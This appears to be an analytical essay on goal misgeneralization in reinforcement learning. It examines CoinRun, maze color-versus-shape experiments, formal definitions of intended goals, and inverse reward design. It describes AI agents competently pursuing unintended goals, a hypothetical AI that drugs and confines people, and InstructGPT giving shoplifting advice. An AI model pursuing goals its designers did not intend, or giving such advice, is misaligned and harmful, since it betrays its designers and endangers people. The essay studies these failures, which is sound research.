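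The same encyclopedia article describes an imaginary case from Paul Pietroski that resembles an experiment on goal misgeneralization. A mutation lets creatures called kimu see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk up to it. Pietroski takes this as evidence that they seek red. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, their internal state represents the absence of snorf. The flag is a distinguishing situation, but both sides can agree on what the kimu do there and still disagree about what their internal state represents.

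One could also say the function is indeterminate. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* notes that people are reluctant to accept this, even when they disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. This reluctance makes more sense for animals, whose minds scientists want to explain, than for a game-playing agent, whose makers can say what they want from it.

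Fred Dretske hoped that learning would settle what an internal state has the function of indicating when evolution leaves this open. He used the example of a species of ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up to their death. Whether they have made a mistake depends on whether the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen or magnetic north. Dretske proposed that an animal that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing gives its internal states a definite function, and can then make mistakes once learning is over. Dennett reports Fodor's objection that the line between learning and later use is arbitrary, since nothing marks the end of learning.

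The CoinRun agent's training had a clear end. That end determines when mistakes become possible, but not which actions count as mistakes.

### What could favor the coin

Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose between generalizations that fit the same data, and some of them favor "get the coin". One is to prefer natural properties. W. V. O. Quine suggested that people project "green" because green emeralds form a natural kind and grue ones do not. By analogy, this preference would rule out the goal "take the coin in training and avoid it afterwards". It is less help in choosing between the coin and the end of the level, since a cartoon coin and the edge of a cartoon level are equally artificial.

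Richard Swinburne's rule for choosing between predicates does not settle which goal is correct. He distinguished *qualitative* predicates, which a person can apply without knowing where or when something is, from *locational* ones, and recommended using the qualitative predicate when the two lead to different predictions. This rule favors the coin over the end of the level, because a person can recognize a coin anywhere but has to know where a spot lies in the level to call it the end. But "go to the wall" is also qualitative and would have earned full reward, so the rule does not choose between the coin and the wall. Swinburne also proposed the rule for predicting what things are like, whereas the intended goal depends on what someone wants. If a robot's owner wants it to return to its charging station, it is right to go to that particular place.

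Reaching the end is probably the simpler goal, since moving right is a simple behavior. How simple a goal is depends on which concepts count as basic, as Goodman's example shows, but for a trained network one can at least ask which behaviors its design makes easy to learn. The answer may help predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't show that the agent should have learned the simpler goal.

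Kripke's own response to the skeptic is that no fact about the woman by herself makes 125 correct. Other speakers in her community treat her as adding correctly when her answers match what they expect. Kripke attributed this view to Wittgenstein, though few commentators agree that Wittgenstein held it. For CoinRun, the correct goal would depend on which community judges the agent. Researchers who identify a task with its reward code would expect the agent to seek the coin. People who grew up with platform games might expect it to finish the level and treat coins as extras.

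If the maker's purpose determines the correct goal, as it does for the vending machine, then the goal is to get the coin for Langosco and colleagues and to reach the end of the level for the second designer. This standard explains better than natural properties or simplicity why the correct goal changes when only the designer changes. But it can identify the correct goal only if the designer's purpose covers levels where the coin is not at the end.

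### The dispute over the word "misgeneralization"

If the data don't determine a correct goal, the term "goal misgeneralization" may be misleading, because it suggests that the agent departed from one. Nate Soares criticized the term in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), mainly because he thinks it combines two different problems. He imagines an AI that tells jokes and buys flowers during training, apparently to make people happy. In one version, it cares about a concept of happiness that matches its designers' only in ordinary cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and drugs them with opiates. In the other, it always had a mixture of goals other than happiness, such as obtaining energy and memory, which happened to produce helpful behavior in training.

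Soares thinks the word is misleading for both AIs, but more so for the second. He compares that AI to primates, which evolved under selection for passing on their genes and later invented condoms. In his view, the primates were never pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so they did not misapply one to a new situation.

A commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, replied that Soares was treating generalization as something an agent does in its mind. Byrnes uses the word to mean that an agent gets rewards in some situations and then acts in others. Whatever determines those later actions is how the agent generalized. The "mis" in "misgeneralization" expresses the programmer's point of view, and Byrnes first explained it as generalizing in a way that makes the programmer unhappy.

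Another commenter, Joe, agreed with this analysis but thought it was a reason to avoid the word "misgeneralization". He argued that the word suggests too strongly that there is some natural correct generalization. He preferred "malgeneralization" for an outcome that he doesn't like but that isn't incorrect.

Byrnes answered that programmers often say their code did the wrong thing when it does something they didn't expect. They mean wrong relative to the specification or the plan in their heads. Byrnes then withdrew the word "unhappy" and described the behavior as wrong relative to what the programmer intended. Joe accepted that people can use "misgeneralization" this way, much as they use "misbehave", but still thought the term confused more than it clarified. Neither was convinced that "malgeneralization" was better, and Joe worried that readers would take "mal" to mean "malicious".

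Joe is right that when training data fit several goals equally well, nothing in the data makes one generalization correct. But Byrnes's example shows that "wrong" can mean more than "unwelcome". A programmer may be unhappy with software that does exactly what she planned, because the plan was bad, or delighted by a bug. Her plan can therefore serve as a standard that doesn't depend on how she feels about the result. The comparison with ordinary software is imperfect, though, because a programmer who writes every step has usually thought about what each step should do, while a designer who trains an agent on generated levels may never have thought about a coin on a ledge.

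Another commenter defended the term by applying it to the agent's behavioral objective, because moving the coin shows that "get the coin" doesn't always describe what the agent does. This explains the experiment's result well, but an observer still needs a reason to treat the failure as the agent's mistake rather than a mistake in the description. An author of the CoinRun paper, commenting on the same post, quoted the paper's definition, which provides a reason by using the training reward to measure success in the new environment. The author also called it "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the situations in training.

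Soares was also worried that a vague term makes the problem look like a lack of skill that smarter AI would overcome. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people mean by "happiness", but says it is difficult to make the AI pursue it. Similarly, a more capable CoinRun agent might guess from general knowledge about games and programmers that its designers wanted the coin. That guess would rely on information from outside the training levels, and even if it were correct, the agent could still run to the end of the level.

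When several goals fit the training data equally well, we need a standard from outside that data to call one of them correct. The standard can't be whatever goal the agent turns out to pursue, because then no agent could ever have the wrong goal. Dennett describes a similar problem with interpreting a frog. If an interpreter describes the frog's target cautiously enough, as "a fly or a pellet or a dark moving spot", the interpreter will never find the frog making a mistake. "Avoid the coin on every level outside training" does allow for mistakes, but no designer had a reason to want it. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" are better candidates, since an agent can fail at either and a designer could have wanted either before the test. To choose between them, we have to look at the reward code or at what the designer wanted.

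## Using the reward function to decide which goal is intended

Experimenters usually take the intended goal to be whatever the *reward function* scores. A reward function is a rule, normally written as code, that assigns rewards based on what happens in the environment. The rule can also apply to situations that never came up in training, so it seems to determine which goal is intended when the training data fit several. In CoinRun, the rule gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, so on this view the goal is to get the coin, even when it lies halfway through the level. Two formal definitions of goal misgeneralization use this idea.

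### The definition by Langosco and colleagues

Langosco and colleagues start from a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to every combination of a state, an action and the state that follows:

$$R: S\times A\times S\to\mathbb{R}$$

The sets $S$ and $A$ contain all valid states and actions, including those the agent never encountered in training. The agent trains to maximize the reward function $R$, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably but now earns low reward because it appears to optimize a different reward function, $R'$. Langosco and colleagues call $R$ the "intended objective" and $R'$ the behavioral objective.

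*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper, called $R$ the "true reward", and the word "intended" came later. Both names are stipulations. The definition includes no argument that $R$ is what the designers wanted on levels they never used, so anyone who applies the definition has already assumed this.

"Appears to optimize" also needs a precise definition, or an agent that moves at random would count as pursuing some odd goal. Langosco and colleagues took theirs from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which proposes a way to calculate whether a system is better described as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its path better than the assumption that it wants to reach the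 ground. A thermostat is a borderline case. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

The calculation compares two weighted averages, or mixtures. For a recorded path $\tau$, the agent mixture averages over possible goals, and the device mixture averages over possible rules $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R'}\eta_{\text{agt}}(R')\,p(\tau\mid R'),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p(\tau\mid d)$$

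The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. Both mixtures allow for mistakes. An agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

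A policy then counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward under $R$ in the new environment and the agent mixture explains its behavior there better than the device mixture does.

### What the agents-and-devices test can decide

A small example shows how the test works. Orseau and colleagues used a grid with four colored balloons as the possible goals. Their devices choose each move from the kind of cell ahead and the previous move. Suppose a triangle takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor, toward the only balloon in that direction. By their formulas, the agent mixture gives this path a probability of about

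$$\frac14\times\frac1{11}\approx0.023$$

where 1/4 is the weight of that balloon and 1/11 comes from averaging over $\varepsilon$. The device mixture gives it

$$\frac{3!\times10!}{13!}\approx0.0035$$

so the triangle is an agent with a probability of about 87%. But an observer who considered 400 goals equally likely, with only this one to the right, would replace 1/4 with 1/400 and arrive at 6%. After 50 such steps, the same observer would be slightly above 50%. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer, and call their definition of agency a relative one.

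In CoinRun, "keep moving right" is a rule that a device could follow. An agent that did nothing else might fail the test, and its low reward would then not count as goal misgeneralization. The trained agent also clears obstacles and dodges enemies, which takes a much longer rule to describe, so the case that it has a goal is stronger. Still, the observer has to choose the lists of goals and devices before applying the test.

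Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid without training any agents. They fixed a start square and a goal square, generated four kinds of path by rule, and named an intended goal for each path.

| Path | Intended goal | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route from a random start to the fixed goal square | The fixed goal square | In-distribution |
| Shortest route from a random start to the fixed goal square | A random square | Goal misgeneralization |
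| Random moves for 50 steps, unless the path crosses the shortest route between the two fixed squares and follows it | The fixed goal square | Capability failure |
| Shortest route from a random start to a random square | That random square | Robust agent |

The third kind imitates a policy that has memorized one route and cannot navigate anywhere else. A successful test would class it as a device and the other three as agents. Low reward would then identify the second kind as goal misgeneralization.

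The first two rows describe the same paths. Their labels differ only because the researchers named a different square as the intended goal in each. The agents-and-devices test can therefore show that something is heading for the fixed goal square, but not whether it should be. The definition takes the intended goal as an input, and the researchers supplied it by hand.

### DeepMind's definition

*Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind paper, has a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. It uses a scoring function $s$, of which a reward function is one kind, and builds up from three terms:

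- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little extra training or prompting is enough to make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch.
- Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if it already performs the corresponding task well there, with no further tuning.
- A *training goal* is a goal consistent with its behavior in training, and a *test goal* is one consistent with its behavior in the test.

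A model can have several training goals at once. The CoinRun agent has at least two, getting the coin and getting to the end. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. When the coins are scattered in the test, the agent's behavior remains consistent only with getting to the end.

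The requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal is an addition to the definition by Langosco and colleagues. Imagine a CoinRun agent that could not learn to jump onto a ledge without starting again from scratch. It might run skillfully to the end of the level and earn nothing, but under DeepMind's definition its failure to take a coin from the ledge would be a lack of skill. (The DeepMind researchers call their account of capability provisional, and "quickly tuned" leaves room for argument.)

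This definition describes the intended goal as the one "given by scoring function s". Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers distinguish the "wishes", which are what the designers have in mind, from the "blueprint", which is the objective the designers use to build the system, and identify $s$ with the blueprint. So "intended" in their definition refers to the designers' attempt to write down what they want, and that attempt may be poor.

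In the flight-booking example, $s$ measures how often the assistant's choice matches that of an intended function $f^*$, which uses Alice's true preferences. The score is therefore defined in terms of an intention that was already specified. It applies to flights outside the training examples only because someone has already written down what Alice wants from every flight.

### How low is low reward?

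Both definitions also need a standard for bad performance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward, and that the DeepMind paper does not formally specify a value to compare performance with. They review several candidate standards, and the choice among them matters even in CoinRun.

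Suppose an agent that runs to the end hits a misplaced coin by accident on 40% of levels and never dies, so that it averages a reward of 4. That is low compared with the best possible average of 10, but fairly high compared with the 0 earned by an agent that stands still, or the little that an agent pressing buttons at random probably earns. Marklund and colleagues call performance detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened with no agent. By that standard, no CoinRun agent's performance can be detrimental, because the game never gives a negative reward.

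The agent that follows a misleading partner through a sequence of colored spheres is a clearer failure, because it earns less reward than it would by doing nothing or moving at random. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, it collects substantial negative reward, while either alternative would usually earn 0 or 1.

Marklund and colleagues wanted a standard for catastrophes, so they added a further reference point, the *orthogonal value*. Roughly, this is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, such as a world arranged at random. If $V^\emptyset$ is the value with no agent and $V^\perp$ is the orthogonal value, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic when

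$$V\le\eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\emptyset$$

In the grid example, $V^\emptyset$ is about 7.8 and $V^\perp$ is 0, so an agent that reduced the value to 3.9 would be halfway to a full catastrophe. Few demonstrations of goal misgeneralization show a drop nearly this large, because small games usually contain nothing for the agent to destroy.

Comparing test reward with training reward is unreliable because the maximum possible reward may differ between the two. In Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues report that the agent earned much less on levels with many keys than on its training levels, which had many chests. But keys limit how many chests an agent can open on the training levels, while the number of chests sets the limit on the test levels, so even an agent that played perfectly could earn less on the test levels.

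The right comparison depends on the claim. To show that an agent fails at the intended goal, an experimenter needs to compare its reward with the best possible reward on the same levels. To show that the agent is not pursuing the coin, she can compare it with an agent that has no information about the coin's location. The DeepMind researchers did this in their copy of CoinRun by making the coin invisible, and their original agent earned almost the same reward as before. None of these comparisons tests whether $R$ was the right measure, since they all use $R$ to calculate reward.

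### Why the method looks safe in CoinRun

This assumption is easy to miss in CoinRun. The code gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, wherever it is, so moving the coin doesn't require changing that rule. The experimenters wrote the rule before they saw what the agent would do, so they could not adjust the goal to make the result more striking. Anyone who doubts their verdict can run the code on a level with the coin on a ledge and check the reward.

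The coin also causes the reward. If an experimenter removed the coin from a training level but left the wall, the agent would reach the end and earn nothing. If she removed the wall instead, the agent would still earn 10. So the reward function already distinguished the coin from the wall before the shift, although no training level showed this. Koch and colleagues discuss a general form of this idea from robustness research, where researchers assume that the mechanism behind the correct answers stays fixed while everything else may change.

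This is a good reason to treat the coin as the intended goal when nobody has said otherwise. It isn't proof, because a designer who wanted an agent that finds exits could have written the same rule for convenience. But unlike a designer who wanted the agent to get the coin, she would have to explain why she chose a rule that gives the wrong answer whenever the coin is moved away from the exit.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

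The reward rule helps far less in Langosco and colleagues' Maze II experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 test runs, after the paper's exclusions. In training, the line was at a random place in the maze, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. But the test mazes contained no yellow line, and the caption's conclusion about the agent is correct only if the designers wanted it to reach lines.

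In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues trained the agent on a yellow gem and tested it with a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it always went to the star. Their caption was also conditional, describing this as an undesirable generalization if the agent was supposed to collect gems. In both versions the agent followed color, and the researchers left readers to suppose that shape mattered. jbkjr and Langosco wrote of the gem and star that when the training reward has "no straightforward generalization", the agent's inductive biases determine what it pursues.

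Applying either definition requires extending the training rule to objects it never covered. The table gives four ways to do this. Each gives a reward of 10 for a yellow line, so all four are identical on every training level.

| Rule | Yellow gem | Red line | Agent that takes the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward yellow lines only | 0 | 0 | Earns 0, the most possible |
| Reward any line | 0 | 10 | Pursues the wrong goal |
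| Reward anything yellow | 10 | 0 | Pursues the intended goal |
| Reward anything yellow and any line | 10 | 10 | Earns full reward |

The result counts as goal misgeneralization only under the second rule. The first rule is the most literal reading of the training task, and under it no choice earns any reward, so the agent loses nothing by choosing the gem.

Looking for the cause of the reward separated the coin from the wall, but it doesn't help choose between color and shape in a later study. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained other agents in the same way to reach a white line. The line is a picture that the experimenters attached to the game's goal object in place of a piece of cheese. The game evidently rewards an agent for reaching that object, whatever its color or shape, so the agent would still earn 10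 if the line were repainted red or redrawn as a yellow gem.

### What the agent in the maze had learned

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then showed that "color or shape" was probably the wrong question. They first found that shrinking the game's image to the size the agent receives made line objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. This weakens the original result, because an agent that heads for the gem when it cannot see the line has not shown a preference for yellow. Under DeepMind's definition, the agent may not have been capable of reaching lines reliably in those mazes.

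They therefore built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes and objects that stay visible. The first agent they trained in it still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

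The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and low in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on green will go to a green line and may ignore a red one, so an observer who tested it only with the green line could conclude that it had learned to seek lines. On a black background, how strongly an agent preferred the green line to the red one accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. Other causes may explain the rest, and at least one agent ranked the green line first, the red line second and the yellow gem last.

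So if the designer wanted lines, a test with green lines would classify some of these agents as successes and others as failures, even though they all had the same designer and reward function. The successful agents would pass because the test object happened to show up in the grid they used. Before claiming that an agent did or didn't learn the intended goal, an experimenter should vary the test objects and train with more than one seed.

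### Rewards that nobody gave

One objection to judging agents by reward in situations they never visited is that this reward had no causal influence on them. For example, one reward function for CoinRun could give 10 for any coin, while another gives 10 only for a coin in the last tenth of the level. Every coin in the original levels is at the end, so the two functions always give the same reward during training. Training an agent with either function, using the same network and random seed, therefore produces the same agent, as it did for the two designers.

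When the coins are scattered, the trained agent counts as a case of goal misgeneralization under the first reward function but not under the second. The two cases differ only in a line of code that never affected training, and it seems strange to classify a failure by something that didn't help cause it.

A good reply is that a standard can be used to judge something without having influenced it. Researchers test an image classifier on photographs it has never seen, using labels that had no effect on its training. If it mislabels a cow on a beach, it has still made an error. Likewise, teachers grade an exam with an answer key that had no effect on the students beforehand.

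This reply defeats the objection in its general form, but the comparison with cows is too favorable to the method. The animal on the beach is a cow whatever the researchers wrote down, so a label can be right or wrong. The coin on a ledge gives a reward of 10 only because the code assigns it that reward, and it would give none under the other reward function. The reply therefore shows that reward outside training can serve as a standard if someone has a reason to adopt it, but the code's existence alone is not such a reason.

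The objection is also right about remedies, because correcting the reward for coins on ledges would produce exactly the same agent if all the training coins stayed at the end of the level. The correction can have an effect only after designers add levels with coins on ledges to training.

### Choosing how to extend the reward

One can also object that extending a reward function beyond training is itself a choice. The rewards an agent received form a finite record, and all four rules for Maze II agree with it. Picking one rule means deciding what was intended, which the reward function was supposed to settle. The CoinRun coauthor who called such an extension "generally sketchy" conceded much of this in the same forum comment and described another flaw. $R$ and $R'$ score only states and actions inside the training environment, so no $R'$ of this kind could correctly describe an agent's goal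 if that goal concerned the world outside it.

The same author defended the definition on practical grounds, because the comment mentioned no known alternative without flaws about as serious. That is a fair reason to keep using the definition, but it doesn't support any particular verdict about which goal is intended.

A stronger defense is that the choice is often easy. Koch and colleagues note that no learner can generalize well to every possible change, so researchers must always assume something about which changes matter. In CoinRun, the assumption is that a coin is still worth 10 when someone moves it. This requires no new rule, it matches what produced the reward in training, and the experimenters assumed it before the test. Rejecting it requires a specific reason, such as the exit designer's. In Maze II, every way of extending the reward function requires a new decision, because the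 test removed the only object that had ever earned a reward. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to treat CoinRun as a fairly secure example of goal misgeneralization and Maze II as a conditional one.

One might still object that it is unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin when the coin and the end of the level were indistinguishable in training. Koch and colleagues anticipated this and replied that the inability to identify the true reward is what makes the problem difficult. They claimed that such agents can end up competently doing what their designers don't want, which may be dangerous even if the behavior was reasonable. This reply works if the designers' wishes are clear, but it doesn't show that the code matches those wishes.

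Experimenters can make their choice of intended goal visible by writing down, before the test, how much each object or outcome is worth and why. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, reaching either object ended the episode, and the researchers gave the two objects different rewards. The rewards recorded which object the agent chose, and swapping them would have changed the scores but not the agent's moves. Experimenters can also avoid the word "intended". Brown and Young fitted scores to their agents' choices, and those scores would be the same whatever the designers had hoped for.

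Sometimes evidence can settle which goal is intended, so that no one has to choose. A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco asked whether adding objects of the same color but different shapes would make the agent follow shape. If the training mazes had contained yellow gems that earned nothing, a reward for anything yellow would not have fit the data. Some of Brown and Young's training mazes contain a second object of this kind, which doesn't affect the reward.

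### When people give the reward

The method is weakest when the reward comes from human judgment, because then there may be no code to run on a new situation. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, on people's preferences between answers, aiming to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

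*Goal Misgeneralization* lists this only as a possible example. The paper suggests that the model was probably trained mostly on innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" lead to the same answers. In that case the model may have learned the simpler goal from correct feedback. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. If they would have preferred the advice on stealing, then the model did what the reward favored, and this was not goal misgeneralization.

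Deciding would require establishing how those people would have judged an answer that most of them never saw. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others not. If so, no single reward function applied to these questions, and extending "the" reward to them has no definite meaning. But OpenAI had stated its aim of making the model harmless, and anyone can see that the advice on stealing conflicts with that aim without knowing what reward it would have received.

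## Using the designer's purpose to decide which goal is intended

OpenAI's stated aim of harmlessness suggests that the intended goal could also be defined as what the designers wanted the system to do. The reward is then only one piece of evidence about what they wanted. This standard can be hard to apply because the designers may never have thought about the situation in which the agent seems to go wrong.

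### Wishes, blueprint and behavior

*Goal Misgeneralization* takes its distinction between the designers' wishes (the *ideal objective*) and their blueprint (the *design objective*) from a 2018 article by Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team. The article also includes a third objective, the *revealed objective* or "behavior", which best describes what the system does.

When the specification the designers wrote differs from what they wanted, the reward is misspecified, which some researchers call outer misalignment. When the system's behavior differs from the written specification, the problem is goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. Under this scheme, goal misgeneralization is a departure from what the designers wrote, even if that isn't what they wanted.

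Designers mostly care about the gap between their wishes and the agent's behavior, which has no name in the scheme. This gap can be zero even when the other two gaps are not. The designer who wanted an agent that finds exits wrote a reward for coins and got an agent that ignores coins and finds exits, so it does what she wanted despite both kinds of misalignment.

To use the designers' wishes as a standard, an experimenter needs evidence of what they wanted. She can look at what they said they wanted, what the task is usually for, how people do it, and what she can infer from the reward about the person who wrote it.

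### What the designers declared

The most direct evidence of the designer's purpose is a statement made before the test, such as "the agent should take the coin wherever it lies". That statement settles which goal is intended on levels with scattered coins, and nobody can adjust it to fit the result. But it has to cover situations where the candidate goals require different behavior. The original description of CoinRun mentions both the coin and the end of the level, so it leaves open which of them the agent should pursue.

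*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists a well-defined intended solution among its requirements for a good test outside the training distribution. If researchers trained a network on photographs and tested it on white noise, the distribution would shift, but there would be no right answer for the network to give.

The same paper retells an anecdote about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by noticing subtle differences in color. This was surprising, because rats have poor color vision. They were actually smelling the paint on the walls, and once the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

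Smell was the wrong cue for the rats to use only because the researchers wanted to measure color vision. Someone who just wanted rats that could get through the maze would not have minded them using smell. So a stated purpose can be specific to the experiment rather than the task, and two people can give the same animal the same rewards while needing it to learn different things.

Declarations also tend to list several aims without ranking them. This is a problem only when the aims conflict, but the test may be about exactly that situation.

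### What the task is usually for

When designers haven't stated a goal, an experimenter can rely on convention. An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* describes CoinRun as a game whose goal is to collect the coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. It gives no argument for this, and most readers won't need one, because players expect to collect coins in games.

Anyone can check a convention before the test, without relying on the designer's memory. But conventions belong to particular groups and often have accidental origins. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image classifiers. The photograph shows a person posing with a fish, and its correct label is "tench". By the field's convention, only the fish is relevant, and a classifier that relies on the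 person is using the wrong feature. The photographer would probably have described the picture differently. The list of labels includes "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so the convention partly reflects which labels were available.

Another of their examples is the Waterbirds dataset. Its makers treat the background of a picture as irrelevant to whether the bird lives on water or on land. A birdwatcher might disagree, since habitat defines the two categories.

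A designer can tell from a convention what other people in the field will assume, so she has a good reason to say in advance if she wants something unusual. If she says nothing, the convention is decent evidence of what she wanted, but she may not have known about it.

### How people would do the task

Geirhos and colleagues rely on people's judgment in a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to go by location. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

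They call the location rule a *shortcut*, a rule that works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions, and they call the shape rule the *intended solution*. They accept that the network could not have inferred from the training pictures which rule was intended, and that the answer is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They choose shape because people typically classify such pictures by shape.

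Unlike a convention, people's understanding of a game's goal can be measured. For CoinRun, an experimenter could ask people who have played only the original levels to play some where the coin's position varies, without telling them the goal. If nearly everyone went for the coin, she would have evidence that people take the goal to be getting the coin. If half of them ran past it, she should hesitate to call the agent's behavior a failure.

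One weakness of using people's judgment as a standard is that people differ. Bell and Wang cite psychologists who found that most psychological studies have used Western, educated participants from rich countries, and that some key results about visual perception change substantially when the participants come from other societies. A standard based on "how a human would do it" may therefore reflect only how a few students did it.

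The other weakness is that designers do not always want a machine to work the way a person does. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine they may want it to do better than people. If a network detected tumors reliably in every hospital from a pattern no radiologist uses, its designers would be pleased. Whether people's judgment is the right standard therefore depends on what the designers want, which is what the experimenter was trying to find out.

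Researchers who study image and language models face this problem constantly, and they have not agreed on a standard. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers about *spurious correlations*, which are patterns in the training data that researchers think a model should not use. Only 12 papers defined them by whether one thing causes the other. The rest mostly used one or more of these standards:

| A model should use a pattern only if | Papers |
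|---|---|
| it holds on new data | 126 |
| it is relevant to the task | 104 |
| using it does no harm | 80 |
| a person would use it | 53 |

The first standard is less objective than it sounds, because no pattern holds in every possible set of data, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which sets they mean. In one well-known case, a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital from a metal token that technicians place on the patient. This pattern would hold for new patients at the same hospitals but fail at others, so whether it "generalizes" depends on where someone plans to use the network.

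### Inferring the purpose from the reward

If the designer isn't available and the task has no clear convention, the reward she wrote may still reveal something about what she wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence about the designer's wishes instead of a definition of them. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it, and when the robot later comes across lava, it drives straight in.

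They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that leads to good behavior in the environment she has in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\tilde w$ is the set of weights that Alice writes for grass, dirt and so on, and $w^*$ is the set that would express what she really wants. $\xi$ is the path a robot follows when given the weights $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\xi)$ describes what is on that path, such as the number of grass squares. The expectation is the average value of the robot's path under $w^*$. $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards.

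Bayes' rule turns this around, to give the probability of each possible set of wishes $w$ after seeing the reward:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$\tilde\phi$ is the average of $\phi(\xi)$ for a robot with Alice's reward, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. We divide by $\tilde Z(w)$ because we learn little about her wishes from good behavior that any other reward would also have produced.

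Some invented numbers show what the formula can and can't reveal. Suppose Alice can either penalize grass, so that the robot goes around it, or not penalize it, so that the robot cuts across. If she dislikes grass, going around is worth 1 to her and cutting across is worth 0. If she doesn't mind grass, the values are reversed. With $\beta=3$, the probability that she writes the penalty if she dislikes grass is

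$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+1}\approx0.95$$

and it is about 0.05 if she doesn't mind. So the penalty favors "she dislikes grass" by 20 to 1.

On a map without lava, the robot takes the same path whether or not Alice penalizes lava. By the formula, she is equally likely to leave out the penalty whether she hates lava or likes it, so the missing penalty is not evidence of either.

The same calculation applies to CoinRun. On the original levels, a reward for coins and a reward for reaching the end produce the same behavior, which is equally good for a designer who wants the coin and one who wants the exit. By this formula, the reward code is therefore no evidence of which designer wrote it.

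This conflicts with the intuition that a person who writes a reward for coins probably wants coins. I think the intuition is closer to the truth, because people usually choose a rule that mentions what they want, and the formula leaves this out.

If, say, 90% of designers who want the coin would reward the coin, and 30% of designers who want the exit would also reward the coin for convenience, then a reward for coins is 3-to-1 evidence that the designer wants the coin. The strength of this evidence depends on how designers actually choose rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model of designers' mistakes was simple and hoped to test better ones on people.

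"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on small maps with a simulated designer, Alice. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The robot considered many goals Alice might have intended and planned for the worst of them. It drove into lava much less often than a robot that took her reward literally, although it did worse when it relied on a classifier that had never seen lava to identify the terrain.

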